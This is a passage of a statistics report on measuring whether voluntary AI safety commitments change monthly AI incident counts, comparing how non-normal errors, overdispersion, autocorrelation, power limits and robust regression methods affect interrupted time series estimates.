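Many statisticians think people worry too much about normality. Gelman (2013), in *What are the key assumptions of linear regression?*, repeats a ranking of the assumptions from his textbook with Jennifer Hill. The most important is that the data measure what the question is about, followed by a correct linear form, independent errors, equal variance and, last, normal errors. A later post on the same blog, *its not about normality its all about reality* (2016), quotes the textbook as saying that normality is typically a minor concern except when predicting individual data points. The University of Melbourne's *Worried about Normality?* also says there is little need to worry if there are enough observations, and gives 120 as a conservative minimum.

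The most thorough evidence comes from *Violating the normality assumption may be the lesser of two evils* (Knief and Forstmeier, 2021). They paired ten distributions, some heavily skewed or full of zeros, as outcome and predictor in all 100 combinations. For each combination and sample size, they simulated 50,000 datasets with no true effect, fitted an ordinary regression to each, and counted how often the predictor was significant at the 5 percent level. The type I error rate stayed between 4.4 and 5.2 percent with 1,000 observations, and between 3.7 and 5.8 percent with 100. With only 10 observations, four of the 100 combinations gave rates of 8.6 to 11 percent, and some others fell as low as 1.5 percent. All four had extreme outliers in the predictor, so one observation could combine an extreme outcome with very high leverage.

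An interrupted time series with segments of equal length is safer than those four cases because its months are evenly spaced. The burst calculation for the 24-month example supports this. A single very large burst in a random month would make the level change significant only if it landed in month 12. The chance of that is one in 24, or 4.2 percent, slightly below the nominal rate.

So non-normal errors have little effect on the rate of false alarms when the segments are balanced and bursts fall at random. They can have a larger effect on statistical power and very small p-values. Knief and Forstmeier also simulated real effects that would be detected half the time in normally distributed data. In samples of 10, the chance of detecting them ranged from 5 to 87 percent, depending on the distributions. Very small p-values were unreliable too. In the worst combination with 100 observations,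 a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰ occurred once in a thousand datasets with no effect.

Twenty-four months is also fewer than most of these authors have in mind. Lumley and colleagues reject the belief that normality is generally required, but they accept that most methods need distributional assumptions in small samples. They cite earlier work on the t-test, a simpler procedure than segmented regression, where removing the effect of skewness took 80 observations when it was extreme and 50 when it was moderate. The exception for predicting individual data points also applies whenever someone asks whether the first month after a commitment was unusually low. Based on the first year of the 24-month example, the 95 percent prediction interval for month 13 is 16 ± 4. Most of that width comes from the scatter of a single month, and averaging does not make that scatter normal.

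*its not about normality its all about reality* quotes a reader who objects that people who depend on p-values misuse the textbook passage to avoid checking their residuals at all. *Most Neuroscience Data Is Not Normally Distributed* warns that non-normal errors are likely to bias coefficients and invalidate p-values, especially in small samples. The warning about p-values in small samples is fair, but the claim about bias is not true in general, because errors that average zero leave the coefficients unbiased whatever their distribution.

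For AI incident logs, the textbook's ranking seems right even with 24 months. Choosing an exponential curve instead of a straight line moved the projection for month 24 about twice as far as the burst did. Non-normality is also only part of the harm from a burst. Even if the p-value were exactly right, the estimate would still be −6.7 for a commitment that had no effect.

### Skew, zeros and uneven variance

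Even without bursts, incident counts are not normally distributed. A count cannot go below zero but has no upper limit, so its distribution has a longer tail on the high side. The skewness of a Poisson count is one divided by the square root of its mean, whereas a symmetric distribution has zero skewness. The skew is mild (0.25) when the expected count is 16 and strong (1.3) when it is 0.59.

The AI Incident Database's autonomous-vehicle series averages 0.59 incidents a month, and Abraham and colleagues never found more than four in one month. A Poisson count with that average would be zero in 56 percent of months, almost exactly the share observed, so the empty months don't need a special explanation, such as something suppressing reports. They do limit what a study could find, because even a policy that ended these incidents completely would lower the count by only 0.59 a month.

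Fitted straight lines are also most likely to fall below zero when the series is sparse. *Reported clinical breast examination activity in Bangladesh, 2019–2025*, an interrupted time series of monthly health records, acknowledges this risk for its low-volume months. Incident counts can't be negative, so if the counterfactual is minus two, any effect measured from it is wrong by at least two incidents.

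Variance that grows with the mean is a bigger problem for a log with rising counts. Along the trend of the 24-month example, a Poisson variance would rise almost sevenfold, from 4 to 27. The example's invented data have much less scatter. With Poisson scatter, the standard error of the level change would be about 3.2 instead of 1.27, and the confidence interval would be roughly ±6.6, where the expected count is 16. A commitment that prevented a third of incidents would usually go undetected, even without a reporting burst.

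Because the two segments are equally long, ordinary least squares would at least estimate that standard error about correctly. With segments of unequal length, the estimate can be wrong. Knief and Forstmeier cite a t-test on groups of 15 and 5 that gave false positives 23 percent of the time when the smaller group had ten times the variance. A fast-growing log with three years of history and one year of follow-up has the same structure, since its shorter segment has the larger, more variable counts.

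### Overdispersion

Poisson scatter assumes that incidents occur independently, but they often do not. One scam campaign or faulty update can lead to many entries. Knief and Forstmeier illustrate the consequence with a butterfly that lands on two plants of different species and lays 50 eggs on each. Treating the 100 eggs as separate choices gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 40 to 60 percent for its preference for the first species. But the butterfly chose only twice, so the correct interval is based on the two landings and runs from 1 to 99 percent.

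The result is overdispersion, which is commonly modeled with a negative binomial distribution. Its variance is μ + αμ², where μ is the expected count and α measures the extra variation. In their model of deepfake incidents, Abraham and colleagues set α to 1.5 and checked values from 0.5 to 2. With α at 1.5 and an expected count of 16, the variance is 400, instead of 16 under a Poisson model, and the standard deviation is 20. The burst in month 12 would then be one standard deviation from the expected count, a deviation that happens in an ordinary year.

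Overdispersion distorts results most when the analyst uses a model that assumes there is none. Horton, Kim and Saitz (2007), in *A cautionary note regarding count models of alcohol consumption*, simulated 2,500 trials at each setting, with 100 people per group and an average of five drinks a day in both groups. A Poisson model gave false positives 5 percent of the time when the data were truly Poisson, 22 percent when the variance was between two and three times the mean, and 47 and 58 percent when it was 8 and 14 times the mean. In a real trial, where the variance was about 14 times the mean, the Poisson model found a significant effect of a counseling session (p = 0.018), while seven other methods all gave p-values above 0.45.

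Knief and Forstmeier found the same pattern. Poisson models fitted to five unsuitable distributions had false positive rates from 0 to 55 percent, while ordinary regression on the same data stayed near 5 percent. An analyst who switches from least squares to a Poisson model because incidents are counts may get a much less reliable false positive rate.

The burst shows how. Without it, the false 8 percent fall that Poisson regression finds in month 13 of the 24-month example has a p-value of 0.68. With 20 extra incidents in month 12, the estimated fall is 42 percent and the p-value is 0.006. Least squares doubted the same burst because it estimates the scatter from the data, whereas the Poisson model assumes it knows the scatter already. The usual check for overdispersion doesn't help here either. It divides the squared deviations, scaled by their expected size, by the degrees of freedom,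 and a result well above 1 is a warning. The answer is 0.7, because the exponential curve bends up toward the burst and the other 23 months are so tidy. (Count models that allow for extra variation, robust regression and bootstraps are all attempts to do better.)

### Why a normality test rarely settles it

Testing the residuals (the observed counts minus the fitted ones) for normality is an obvious precaution, but it can mislead. Knief and Forstmeier repeat the standard criticism that these tests have little power in small samples and almost always reject normality in large ones. The tests therefore tend to miss departures from normality in small samples, where they matter, and to flag harmless ones in large samples. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin advise against the tests for similar reasons, adding that a small sample may not contain enough information to reject normality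 even when ignoring non-normality is dangerous.

A skewness test on 24 months of data can easily miss non-normal errors, as a rough calculation shows. If the deviations were normal, the skewness measured from 24 of them would still vary from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 0.47. A test at the 5 percent level therefore rejects normality only if the measured skewness is at least about 0.9. A Poisson count with an average of five has a true skewness of 0.45, so the test would miss this skewness most of the time.

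Fitting the lines also hides part of a burst, because a high-leverage month pulls the line toward itself. The residual for month 12 contains only 70 percent of any burst there. A burst of five incidents in that month would shift the level change by −1.7. A standard outlier test compares each month's residual with the scatter of the other months and corrects for testing all 24 months. The t-statistic for month 12 would be 3.4, just below the threshold of roughly 3.6 for flagging an outlier.

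A burst of 20 would fail any of these tests, but it is also obvious from a plot of the series. Passing a normality test is no reason to trust the ±2.7. For smaller bursts, it is more useful to measure each month's influence directly by refitting the model 24 times, leaving out a different month each time, and reporting how much the level change moves.

### Recording artefacts and real harm

Whether a burst belongs in the series depends on what happened that month, which the analyst can't tell from the counts and has to find out by reading the entries.

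Some bursts are recording errors. An editor may have entered one event three times, or given a batch of old events the date of the article that described them. The analyst can correct these errors by merging the duplicates or moving the events to the months when they happened. The same rule should apply to every month, since correcting only the months that look odd lets the analyst choose the result. Other entries describe real, correctly dated events that would have gone unrecorded in a month with less searching, like those from the AI Incident Database editor's search of the Kosovo press. The analyst should not delete these as errors. The search effort changed, so the remedy is to compare months with similar effort or leave that source out of the whole series.

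A real cluster of harm has to stay in the record. Automatically trimming extreme values, which is common in other fields, can remove the very incidents a policy is meant to prevent. *Transfer-workflow optimization in a regional chest pain center network reduces door-in–door-out time* studied how long heart attack patients wait at one hospital before transfer to another. The study dropped the slowest 5 percent of transfers in each period before averaging, on the grounds that extreme delays came from atypical clinical pathways. This gives a steadier series for typical patients, but the study cannot show whether the new workflow shortened the worst delays, which are presumably the most dangerous.

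It can make sense to leave a month out of the trend even when its spike is real. Prescriptions in New Hampshire did rise in the month before its Medicaid cap, but the coming cap caused the rise. Fitting lines to the monthly figures that Wagner and colleagues published gives an immediate drop of 2.44 prescriptions without that month and 2.64 with it. The choice hardly mattered because the drop was large and the earlier series covered 20 months. With an AI incident log and a modest effect, the same choice could change the conclusion.

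Suppose that the 20 extra incidents in month 12 were real, that clusters like this used to happen about once a year, and that the commitment ended them. The true benefit is then 20 incidents a year. Segmented regression estimates it at 131 with the burst included and at zero with the burst removed. Both estimates are far off because the model measures changes in level and slope, while the commitment changed how often a rare event occurs. Counting clusters separately would address that change, but one cluster in the first year and none in the second is very weak evidence that the commitment worked. If it had done nothing and clusters still came at random about once a year, 37 percent of years would have none.

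## Simulations and re-analyses of short, autocorrelated series

A burst that lasts one month distorts the fitted lines. A surge that fades over several months also distorts them, and because it is a form of positive autocorrelation, it makes the reported standard errors too small. Many analysts in other fields ignore autocorrelation. *Proportion Outcomes in Interrupted Time Series Analysis* (Linden, 2026) cites a review of published series in which researchers acknowledged autocorrelation for only 63 percent of the series and estimated its size for 1 percent.

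### Why the standard error comes out too small

In the simplest form of autocorrelation, with a single ρ, deviations k months apart have a correlation of ρᵏ. The usual formula for the variance of an average leaves these correlations out. In a long series, including them multiplies the variance by

1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

At ρ = 0.4 the factor is 2.33, so the true standard error is √2.33, or about 1.5, times the reported one. With 24 months of such data, we can estimate an average about as precisely as with 10 independent months. The true standard error is 1.2 times the reported one at ρ = 0.2 and three times at ρ = 0.8.

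That factor applies to the average of a long series, not to the level change in a 24-month series. With 12 months on each side and ρ = 0.4, the true standard error of the level change is about 1.4 times the one that ordinary least squares reports. Most of the gap arises because autocorrelation makes the estimate vary 27 percent more from one series to another. The rest arises because the fitted lines partly follow slow swings in the counts, so the residuals understate the real scatter by about 10 percent. A test at the 5 percent level would then find an effect roughly 15 percent of the time when the commitment had none.

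The tilting also hides the autocorrelation. If the true deviations are independent, the residuals from two fitted 12-month lines have an average correlation of about −0.17 with the previous month's, because a line fitted to a dozen points leaves residuals that change sign often. If the true ρ is 0.4, this correlation is only about 0.1. An analyst who estimates ρ from the residuals will usually conclude that there is little autocorrelation to correct.

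### Four corrections

Newey-West standard errors change the estimated uncertainty but not the fitted lines. The method multiplies each residual by the residuals from one or more months earlier and adds these products to the variance formula, with weights that shrink as the gap grows. It needs no model of the autocorrelation, but the analyst has to choose how many months back to go, and the products are very noisy when there are only a couple of dozen residuals.

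Prais-Winsten regression assumes the simple one-month form of autocorrelation and removes it. The analyst fits the lines, estimates ρ from the residuals, subtracts ρ times the previous month's value from every count and every predictor, and fits again. If ρ is 0.4, a count of 17 that follows a count of 16 becomes 17 − 0.4 × 16 = 10.6. The analyst repeats these steps until the estimate of ρ converges. Because the first month has no earlier month to subtract, the method multiplies its count and predictors by √(1 − ρ²) instead of discarding them.

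Autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models estimate the lines and the error pattern together by maximum likelihood, meaning they use the values that make the observed counts most probable. They can represent more complicated patterns, such as a deviation that depends on the previous three months.

Maximum likelihood tends to underestimate the residual variance in short series because it treats the fitted lines as the true ones. In the 24-month example, with no autocorrelation in the model, it would estimate the variance at 2 instead of 2.4 because it does not adjust for the four fitted coefficients. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) adjusts for them by estimating the scatter and the autocorrelation from the part of the data that the lines cannot fit. The analyst can add a Satterthwaite adjustment, which widens the confidence interval to account for uncertainty in the standard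 error.

### How the corrections performed

*Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* compared these methods on simulated series with known true effects. The simulations combined eight pairs of level and slope changes, five values of ρ from 0 to 0.8, and 20 series lengths from 6 to 100 points, for a total of 800 scenarios. Each scenario had 10,000 series, all with the interruption at the midpoint.

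All the methods estimated the level and slope changes without bias, but the coverage of their 95 percent confidence intervals (how often the intervals contain the true value) was mostly below 95 percent. Every method underestimated the autocorrelation, and with fewer than 24 points the estimates were often negative. REML came closest to the true autocorrelation.

When the errors were autocorrelated, the confidence interval coverage of ordinary least squares fell as the series got longer. Newey-West followed a similar pattern, and its coverage stayed under 90 percent for all but the longest series with low autocorrelation. REML with the Satterthwaite adjustment was the only method that generally reached 95 percent when autocorrelation was present. Its coverage exceeded 95 percent in some scenarios with more than 30 points, which reduced its power.

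In series with fewer than 12 points, ordinary least squares had better coverage than any of the corrections, even when ρ was large, because correcting with a badly underestimated ρ is worse than not correcting at all. REML also failed to produce an estimate in about 30 percent of those series. The researchers therefore recommend ordinary least squares up to about 12 points and REML for longer series, with a minimum of 24 points for a new study. At 24 points, REML with the Satterthwaite adjustment had coverage close to 95 percent for values of ρ up to 0.6. Yearly counts of AI incidents would usually give a series short enough for ordinary least squares, and the 24-month example just meets the minimum for a new study.

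Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues (2023) made a different recommendation in *In praise of Prais‐Winsten*. They simulated 20 patterns of autocorrelation that lasted up to three months, with 20 to 300 points per series. In series of 50 points or fewer, average coverage was 88 percent for Prais-Winsten, 84 percent for ordinary least squares, 81 percent for the ARIMA-type models and 74 percent for Newey-West. Coverage was lowest, at 65 percent, for the model with the same three-month structure that had generated the data. That model had three autocorrelation parameters to estimate, and in short series the errors in those estimates outweighed the benefit of using the correct structure.

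The two recommendations conflict less than they appear to. Bottomley and colleagues did not include REML with the simple one-month pattern in their main comparison, and for series under 20 points they too suggest REML with the Satterthwaite adjustment, or no correction. Neither study supports Newey-West for short series. For 24 months of incident counts, the evidence favors REML with one autocorrelation parameter and the Satterthwaite adjustment, and Prais-Winsten is a reasonable second analysis.

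### Autocorrelation that lasts longer than a month

Public attention to a scandal may not fade at the constant rate that a single ρ implies. Linden (2026), in *Multiple-group (Controlled) Interrupted Time Series Analysis with Higher-Order Autoregressive Errors*, simulated deviations that depended directly on the previous two or three periods. Each dataset had one treated series and four comparison series, with 10 to 100 periods, and Linden tested for a change in trend.

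Newey-West performed poorly. With strong autocorrelation over two periods (coefficients of 0.7 and 0.2), it reported a nonexistent effect in about 22 percent of the shortest series and about 50 percent of the longest. With autocorrelation over three periods, the rate rose from 21 percent in the shortest series to 57 percent in the longest. The method accounts for correlation across only a few periods, so it misses most of a dependence that lasts for dozens, and the omission matters more as the series gets longer. The false positive rate for Prais-Winsten never rose much above 13 percent. Fitting one lag instead of two also made almost no difference when the true number was two, which is reassuring when there is too little data to determine the number of lags.

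An invented example in the same paper shows how this could mislead a decision. It follows average blood glucose for 360 days in five medical practices, one of which starts a lifestyle program halfway through. The program's true effect on the trend is −0.08 units a day. In the version with three-day dependence, the Newey-West estimate was −0.143 (p < 0.001) and the Prais-Winsten estimate was −0.092 (p = 0.24). The Newey-West estimate correctly indicated an effect, but its confidence interval (−0.186 to −0.100) excluded the true value, so a reader would have been confident in an overestimate of the effect.

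False alarms can be even more common when the outcome is a proportion. In *Beta Regression with Autoregressive Errors for Interrupted Time Series Analysis*, Linden (2026) simulated single series of proportions and found that a standard proportion model with Newey-West errors gave false alarms more than 60 percent of the time in short series with strong autocorrelation. A model that estimated the proportions and the autocorrelation together did better in most scenarios, but its false alarm rate was also too high when strong dependence lasted three periods. The OECD's figure for incidents as a share of AI news is a proportion.

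All of these results probably overstate how well the methods would perform on an incident log. The errors in the 800 scenarios and in Linden's controlled series came from a normal distribution with constant variance, so no month had a burst and the scatter did not grow with the counts. An incident log breaks both conditions, so even REML's coverage at 24 points is a best case.

### The Durbin-Watson test

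Many analysts first test for autocorrelation, usually with the Durbin-Watson test, and correct for it only if they find it. The test statistic is the sum of the squared month-to-month changes in the residuals, divided by the sum of the squared residuals. It ranges from 0 to 4, and a value near 2 indicates no autocorrelation. With 24 months and four fitted coefficients, a value below about 1.10 is evidence of positive autocorrelation, a value above about 1.66 is treated as showing none, and values in between are inconclusive.

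The test rarely detects autocorrelation in series as short as the ones that matter here. *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* found that, with 48 points and a true ρ of 0.2, the test detected autocorrelation in 7 percent of series, wrongly reported none in 63 percent and was inconclusive in the other 30 percent. With 24 points and an extreme ρ of 0.8, it detected autocorrelation in only 26 percent, and below 12 points it never did. The test misses autocorrelation because the residual correlations are shrunken. In a 24-month series with a true ρ of 0.4, the statistic averages about 1.7, which counts as no autocorrelation under the test.

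The researchers advise using the test only in series of more than 100 points, and never to decide whether to correct. Linden advises examining the residuals, choosing a pattern of autocorrelation that fits them, and checking again afterwards, which seems to contradict this. But Linden's main example of autocorrelation is a series of 120 monthly figures on opioid prescribing in the US veterans' health system. The original study had not reported checking for autocorrelation, and the fitted lines looked much the same with and without a correction. Linden estimated ρ at 0.26, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.43. Ten years of data left that much uncertainty, so one year on each side of a commitment is too little to choose between patterns. The analyst should choose the correction in advance and apply it regardless of the residuals.

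### The same published data, analyzed six ways

Simulations can show which method is right, but not how often the choice of method matters in practice. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* (Turner, Karahalios and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 190 series from public health studies published between 2013 and 2017, with data mostly read off published graphs. It applied ordinary least squares, Newey-West, Prais-Winsten, ARIMA errors, and REML with and without the Satterthwaite adjustment to each series.

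Pairs of methods differed on statistical significance at the 5 percent level in 4 to 25 percent of cases, depending on the pair. Newey-West and the adjusted REML differed most often. The level change was significant under Newey-West but not under the adjusted REML in 20 percent of series, and the reverse was true in 1 percent. Someone who tried several methods and reported the most favorable result would therefore often have a significant effect to report.

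The true effects are unknown, so the re-analysis can't show which answer was correct. But its estimates of autocorrelation (ρ) match the simulations. The median was 0.20 with REML and 0.04 or 0.05 with ARIMA errors and Prais-Winsten. In series of at least 100 points, the three methods nearly agreed, at 0.19 to 0.23. This suggests that ARIMA errors and Prais-Winsten underestimate autocorrelation in short series, rather than that short series have less of it. In most series with fewer than 48 points, the confidence interval for ρ included zero.

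A study of hospital infections shows what the disagreement looks like in a single case. A hospital began cleaning rooms with dilute bleach after patients left, to reduce infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*. The series had 10 months before the change and 24 after. *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* gives six estimates of the level change, in infections per 1,000 patient-days:

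| Method | Level change | 95 percent confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newey-West | −0.44 | −0.71 to −0.17 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary least squares | −0.44 | −0.76 to −0.13 | 0.008 |
| Prais-Winsten | −0.42 | −0.75 to −0.09 | 0.014 |
| REML | −0.37 | −0.72 to −0.01 | 0.044 |
| ARIMA errors | −0.42 | −0.89 to 0.05 | 0.079 |
| REML with Satterthwaite adjustment | −0.37 | −0.82 to 0.09 | 0.095 |

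The estimates are similar, and all of them suggest that infections probably fell. The p-values range from 0.002 to 0.095, and the smallest comes from the method that did worst in the simulations by Bottomley and Linden. The Durbin-Watson statistic was 1.86, so an analyst who relied on the Durbin-Watson test would have used ordinary least squares and reported p = 0.008.

The choice of method can also matter in longer series. Bottomley and colleagues re-analyzed 155 months of childhood pneumonia admissions in Kenya, before and after the introduction of a vaccine. The estimated reduction was between 26 and 28 percent with every method, but the intervals differed. The interval from ordinary least squares ran from 12 to 40 percent, while the one from Prais-Winsten ran from −2 to 47 percent, which includes zero.

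### How large an effect could 24 months reveal?

A confidence interval can be correct but too wide to be useful. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size, and researchers conventionally aim for 80 percent. Beard, Brown and Shahab (2025) note in *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research* that few published interrupted time series include a formal power calculation. The calculation for the 24-month design takes only a few steps.

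Suppose monthly noise has a standard deviation of 4, as Poisson counts near 16 do, instead of the 1.55 in the 24-month example. The standard error of the level change is then 3.28. With 20 degrees of freedom, an estimate is significant if it is at least 2.09 standard errors from zero, and the true effect has to be a further 0.86 standard errors away for 80 percent of estimates to pass that threshold. The smallest level change the study could reliably detect is therefore 2.95 × 3.28, or about 9.7 incidents. Since the expected count in month 13 is 16, the commitment would have to prevent about 60 percent of incidents from its first month.

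Few voluntary commitments could plausibly do that. One that prevented a third of incidents would give a significant result about one time in three, and one that prevented a tenth would do so about 7 percent of the time, hardly more often than one that prevented none. An estimated change has to reach 6.8 incidents, or 43 percent of the expected count, to be significant, so any significant estimate for either commitment would overstate the size of its effect.

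Longer series help, but slowly. If the scatter and the expected count stay the same:

| Months on each side | Smallest level change with 80 percent power | Share of an expected 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9.7 | 60 percent |
| 24 | 6.6 | 41 percent |
| 48 | 4.6 | 29 percent |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25 percent |

Detecting a 25 percent fall would take more than ten years of data in total. No AI incident log is likely to keep the same trend, editors and definitions for that long.

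These figures assume independent months. With ρ at 0.4, the detectable change in the 24-month design rises to about 12 incidents, or three-quarters of the expected count, even if the analyst knows ρ exactly. Having to estimate a complicated error pattern reduces power further. In a test by Bottomley and colleagues with 50 points and no autocorrelation, power was 42 percent with ordinary least squares and 33 percent with a three-parameter error model whose intervals had been properly widened.

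### Published power simulations

*A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length* (Linden, 2025) simulated single series with 10 to 100 periods. With 20 periods and ρ at 0.5, 80 percent power required a level change of 30 percent. This is lower than 60 percent because the simulated series had less relative scatter. They started at 10 with a standard deviation of 1, so a 30 percent change equaled three standard deviations. For counts near 16 with Poisson scatter, three standard deviations is 12 incidents, the same as in the calculation above. The study used Newey-West standard errors, which produce false alarms that also count as detections, so the true requirement is probably higher. Series of 10 periods gave unreliable results throughout.

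Count models can also have low power in short series. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2019) simulated Poisson and negative binomial series with 18 to 96 points in *Simulation-based power and sample size calculation for designing interrupted time series analyses*. With 24 points and no dependence between months, a Poisson model detected a 63 percent fall in only 31 percent of series. It detected a rise of the same size on a log scale, to 2.7 times the old level, in 59 percent. A fall, which is what safety policies aim for, is harder to detect because it leaves fewer incidents from which to estimate the new level.

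A power of 31 percent is much lower than the 24-month calculation gives for a fall of that size, probably because the counts were smaller. Working backwards from both percentages gives an average of two or three incidents a month, compared with 16 in the example. Power would be lower still for the AI Incident Database's autonomous-vehicle series, which averages 0.59 incidents a month. Power for the same fall was 20 percent with the extra variation of a negative binomial distribution.

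However, some of the negative binomial results are hard to believe. Liu and colleagues report that, with 24 points, a joint test of level and slope had 46 percent power to detect a small fall in negative binomial data but 10 percent in Poisson data. The extra noise in negative binomial data cannot make a small effect easier to detect, so the test was presumably rejecting the null hypothesis too often, whether or not there was an effect. Each figure also comes from only 200 simulated series, which leaves a margin of error of up to 7 percentage points either way.

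### Rules about minimum length

Published rules of thumb for how many time points a series needs vary widely. Linden lists recommendations of 3, 8 and 10 points on each side of the interruption, and Beard and colleagues cite one of 50 to 100 points in total. Beard and colleagues object that such rules do not account for the variability of the data or the size of the effect. They offer a free web application that simulates power for a chosen noise level, error pattern and form of effect, including temporary effects. An analyst could run it before a commitment takes effect, estimating the noise level from the earlier months.

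*The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a simulation study prompted by learning losses during pandemic school closures, argues that the design can be strong even with few time points. This is true when the effect is large, the trend is simple, and each point is precise, as an average over thousands of pupils can be. A monthly count of 16 incidents is less precise, with a standard deviation of a quarter of its value, and the underlying trend may be curved.

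Using weekly instead of monthly counts does not make up for a short series. Two years of weekly data give 104 points, enough to satisfy the strictest of these rules, but the expected count falls from 16 a month to 3.7 a week. With Poisson scatter, the standard error of the level change is about 20 percent of the expected count in both cases, because the log contains the same incidents. Weekly counts are also likely to be more strongly autocorrelated, since one news story can run for several weeks.

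## Robust regression, count models and bootstraps

A burst of incidents in one month shifts the estimate, while autocorrelation and overdispersion mostly make it look more certain than it is. Robust regression addresses the first problem by limiting how far one month can pull the fitted line. Count models and bootstraps address the second, mainly by changing the standard error. This section tests the methods on the 24-month example with 20 extra incidents in month 12, where ordinary least squares gives a level change of −6.7 even though the commitment had no effect.

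### An indicator for the burst month

The simplest remedy gives the burst a coefficient of its own:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁·t + β₂·Dₜ + β₃·(t − T)·Dₜ + β₄·Bₜ + εₜ

Bₜ is 1 in month 12 and 0 in every other month. Since β₄ can take any value, the model fits month 12 exactly, and the other coefficients are the same as if that month were missing. The line through months 1 to 11 reaches about 15.5 in month 13 and the later line is at 16, so the level change is +0.47, with a standard error of 1.43. A burst of 200 incidents would give the same result. The standard error is slightly higher than the original 1.27 because the earlier line is now fitted to 11 months and is extrapolated two months past its data.

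That standard error is right if the analyst had a reason to single out month 12 before seeing its count, such as an editor's note about a batch of added entries. More often, the analyst adds the indicator after plotting the series and seeing the spike. Chen and Bien (2017), in *Valid Inference Corrected for Outlier Removal*, call this "detect-and-forget" because the analyst uses the data to choose which points to remove, then calculates confidence intervals as if the remaining points were the original dataset.

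Their illustration has 19 ordinary points and one that they shifted upward. They removed whichever point had the largest Cook's distance, a measure of how much one observation moves the fitted line:

Dᵢ = eᵢ² / (p·s²) × hᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)²

Here eᵢ is the residual, hᵢ the leverage, s² the residual variance and p the number of coefficients. When the shifted point was far from the others, the usual intervals still had 95 percent coverage. With smaller shifts the procedure sometimes removed an ordinary point instead, and coverage fell.

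The burst of 20 is easy to identify because month 12 has a Cook's distance of 1.8, whereas no month exceeds 0.1 in the series without the burst. A burst of five is harder because an analyst could reasonably keep or drop it. Always dropping the month with the largest scaled residual is a neutral rule, but if there were no burst and the deviations were normal, it would remove about a quarter of the sum of squared residuals and make the reported standard error roughly a tenth too small.

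Chen and Bien correct the intervals by conditioning on the rule having picked those points. The correction works for formal rules such as a Cook's distance cutoff, but not for choosing points by eye from a plot, and it assumes independent normal deviations. For an incident log, it is easier to write the rule down in advance, for instance by including an indicator for every month with a documented batch of entries, both before and after the interruption. An indicator for month 13 would also absorb any brief effect of the commitment, so it needs extra care.

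### Huber and least-absolute-deviation regression

Robust regression does not require anyone to name the bad month. Least squares lets a month's pull on the line grow in proportion to its residual. Huber's alternative puts a ceiling on the pull by minimizing the sum of

ρ(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ λ, and λ|r| − λ²/2 if |r| > λ

where r is a residual and λ is a threshold. The computer finds the minimum by repeated weighting:

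1. Fit the lines by least squares and calculate the residuals.
2. Give each month a weight of 1 if its residual is within λ, and λ/|r| if it is not.
3. Refit with those weights, recalculate the residuals, and repeat until the lines stop moving.

With λ at 2.5 incidents, close to the usual default for these data, month 12 gets a weight of 0.12. The level change is −0.7 and the slope change is −0.08, so the commitment appears to have prevented 14 incidents over the year instead of 131. Some of the bias remains because the burst still affects the fit as much as a residual of 2.5 would.

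Redescending methods, such as Tukey's biweight, go further and give zero weight to any month whose distance from the fitted line exceeds a cutoff. Raza, Talib and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing performance in the presence of outliers with redescending M-estimators*, propose a new one and test it on price growth in China from 1940 to 1948. Growth was about 2 percent in each of the first seven years, 15.5 percent in the eighth and 364 percent in the last. Least squares estimates that the rate rose by 25 percentage points a year, while the robust methods put the rise at about 0.1. Raza and colleagues treat the fall in the sum of squared errors, from 78,533 to under 1, as a success. But the least-squares line has the smallest possible sum over all nine years, so the robust figure must leave out the extreme years. Those years were a real inflation crisis, and on an incident log the same method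 would discard a real cluster of harm as readily as a data-entry mistake.

Least-absolute-deviation regression minimizes the sum of the absolute residuals, so the size of a burst doesn't affect the fit, just as it doesn't affect a median. In the 24-month example, the original line, 3 + t, is still a best fit after the burst, but a line through the counts for months 2 and 8 fits equally well and reaches 18.7 in month 13. Across all the tied lines in both years, the level change could be anything from −3.9 to +2.4. Software will report one of these fits and may not indicate that there are others. Exact ties like these come from small whole-number counts.

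Both methods also need enough ordinary months to outweigh the bad one. Suppose the log had only three months after the commitment and the burst of 20 fell in the first of them. The least-absolute line would run through the first and third months, so the estimated level change would include all 20 extra incidents, compared with 16.7 of them under least squares.

### Rank-based regression

Rank-based regression replaces the size of each residual's pull with its rank. It minimizes Jaeckel's dispersion function, which Tasdan (2026), in *Smoothed Rank-Based Regression Estimation Using Wilcoxon Score Functions*, writes as

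D(β) = Σ a(R(eᵢ))·eᵢ, with a(i) = √12·(i/(n + 1) − 1/2)

R(eᵢ) is the rank of residual i among all n, from 1 for the lowest to n for the highest. The function a turns the rank into a score. With 24 months, the highest residual has a score of 1.59, the lowest −1.59, and those in the middle have scores near zero. Month 12 therefore has the same pull on the fitted lines, 1.59, whether the burst is 20 incidents or 200. *An Assumption-Free Exact Test For Fixed-Design Linear Models With Exchangeable Errors* (2019) gives an equivalent form, in which minimizing D means minimizing the sum of the absolute differences |eᵢ − eⱼ| between all pairs of residuals. Adding a constant to every residual doesn't change these differences, so the analyst estimates the overall height of the lines afterwards, usually from the median residual.

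In the 24-month example with the burst, D is smallest at the original lines, and the estimated level and slope changes are both exactly 0. (The exact zero is partly luck, since the example has many tied residuals.)

| Method | Level change | Incidents apparently prevented in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | −6.7 | 131 |
| Indicator for month 12 | +0.5 | −9 |
| Huber, λ = 2.5 | −0.7 | 14 |
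| Rank-based | 0 | 0 |

This protection sacrifices little precision when there are no outliers. In long series, the rank-based estimate is about 95 percent as efficient as least squares with normal errors, and 150 percent as efficient with heavier-tailed Laplace errors. Tasdan's simulations used a version with smoothed ranks, which handles ties better. With 20 points and a tenth of the errors drawn with ten times the usual standard deviation, this version's mean squared error was about a quarter of that of least squares. With normal errors, it was 22 percent higher than that of least squares.

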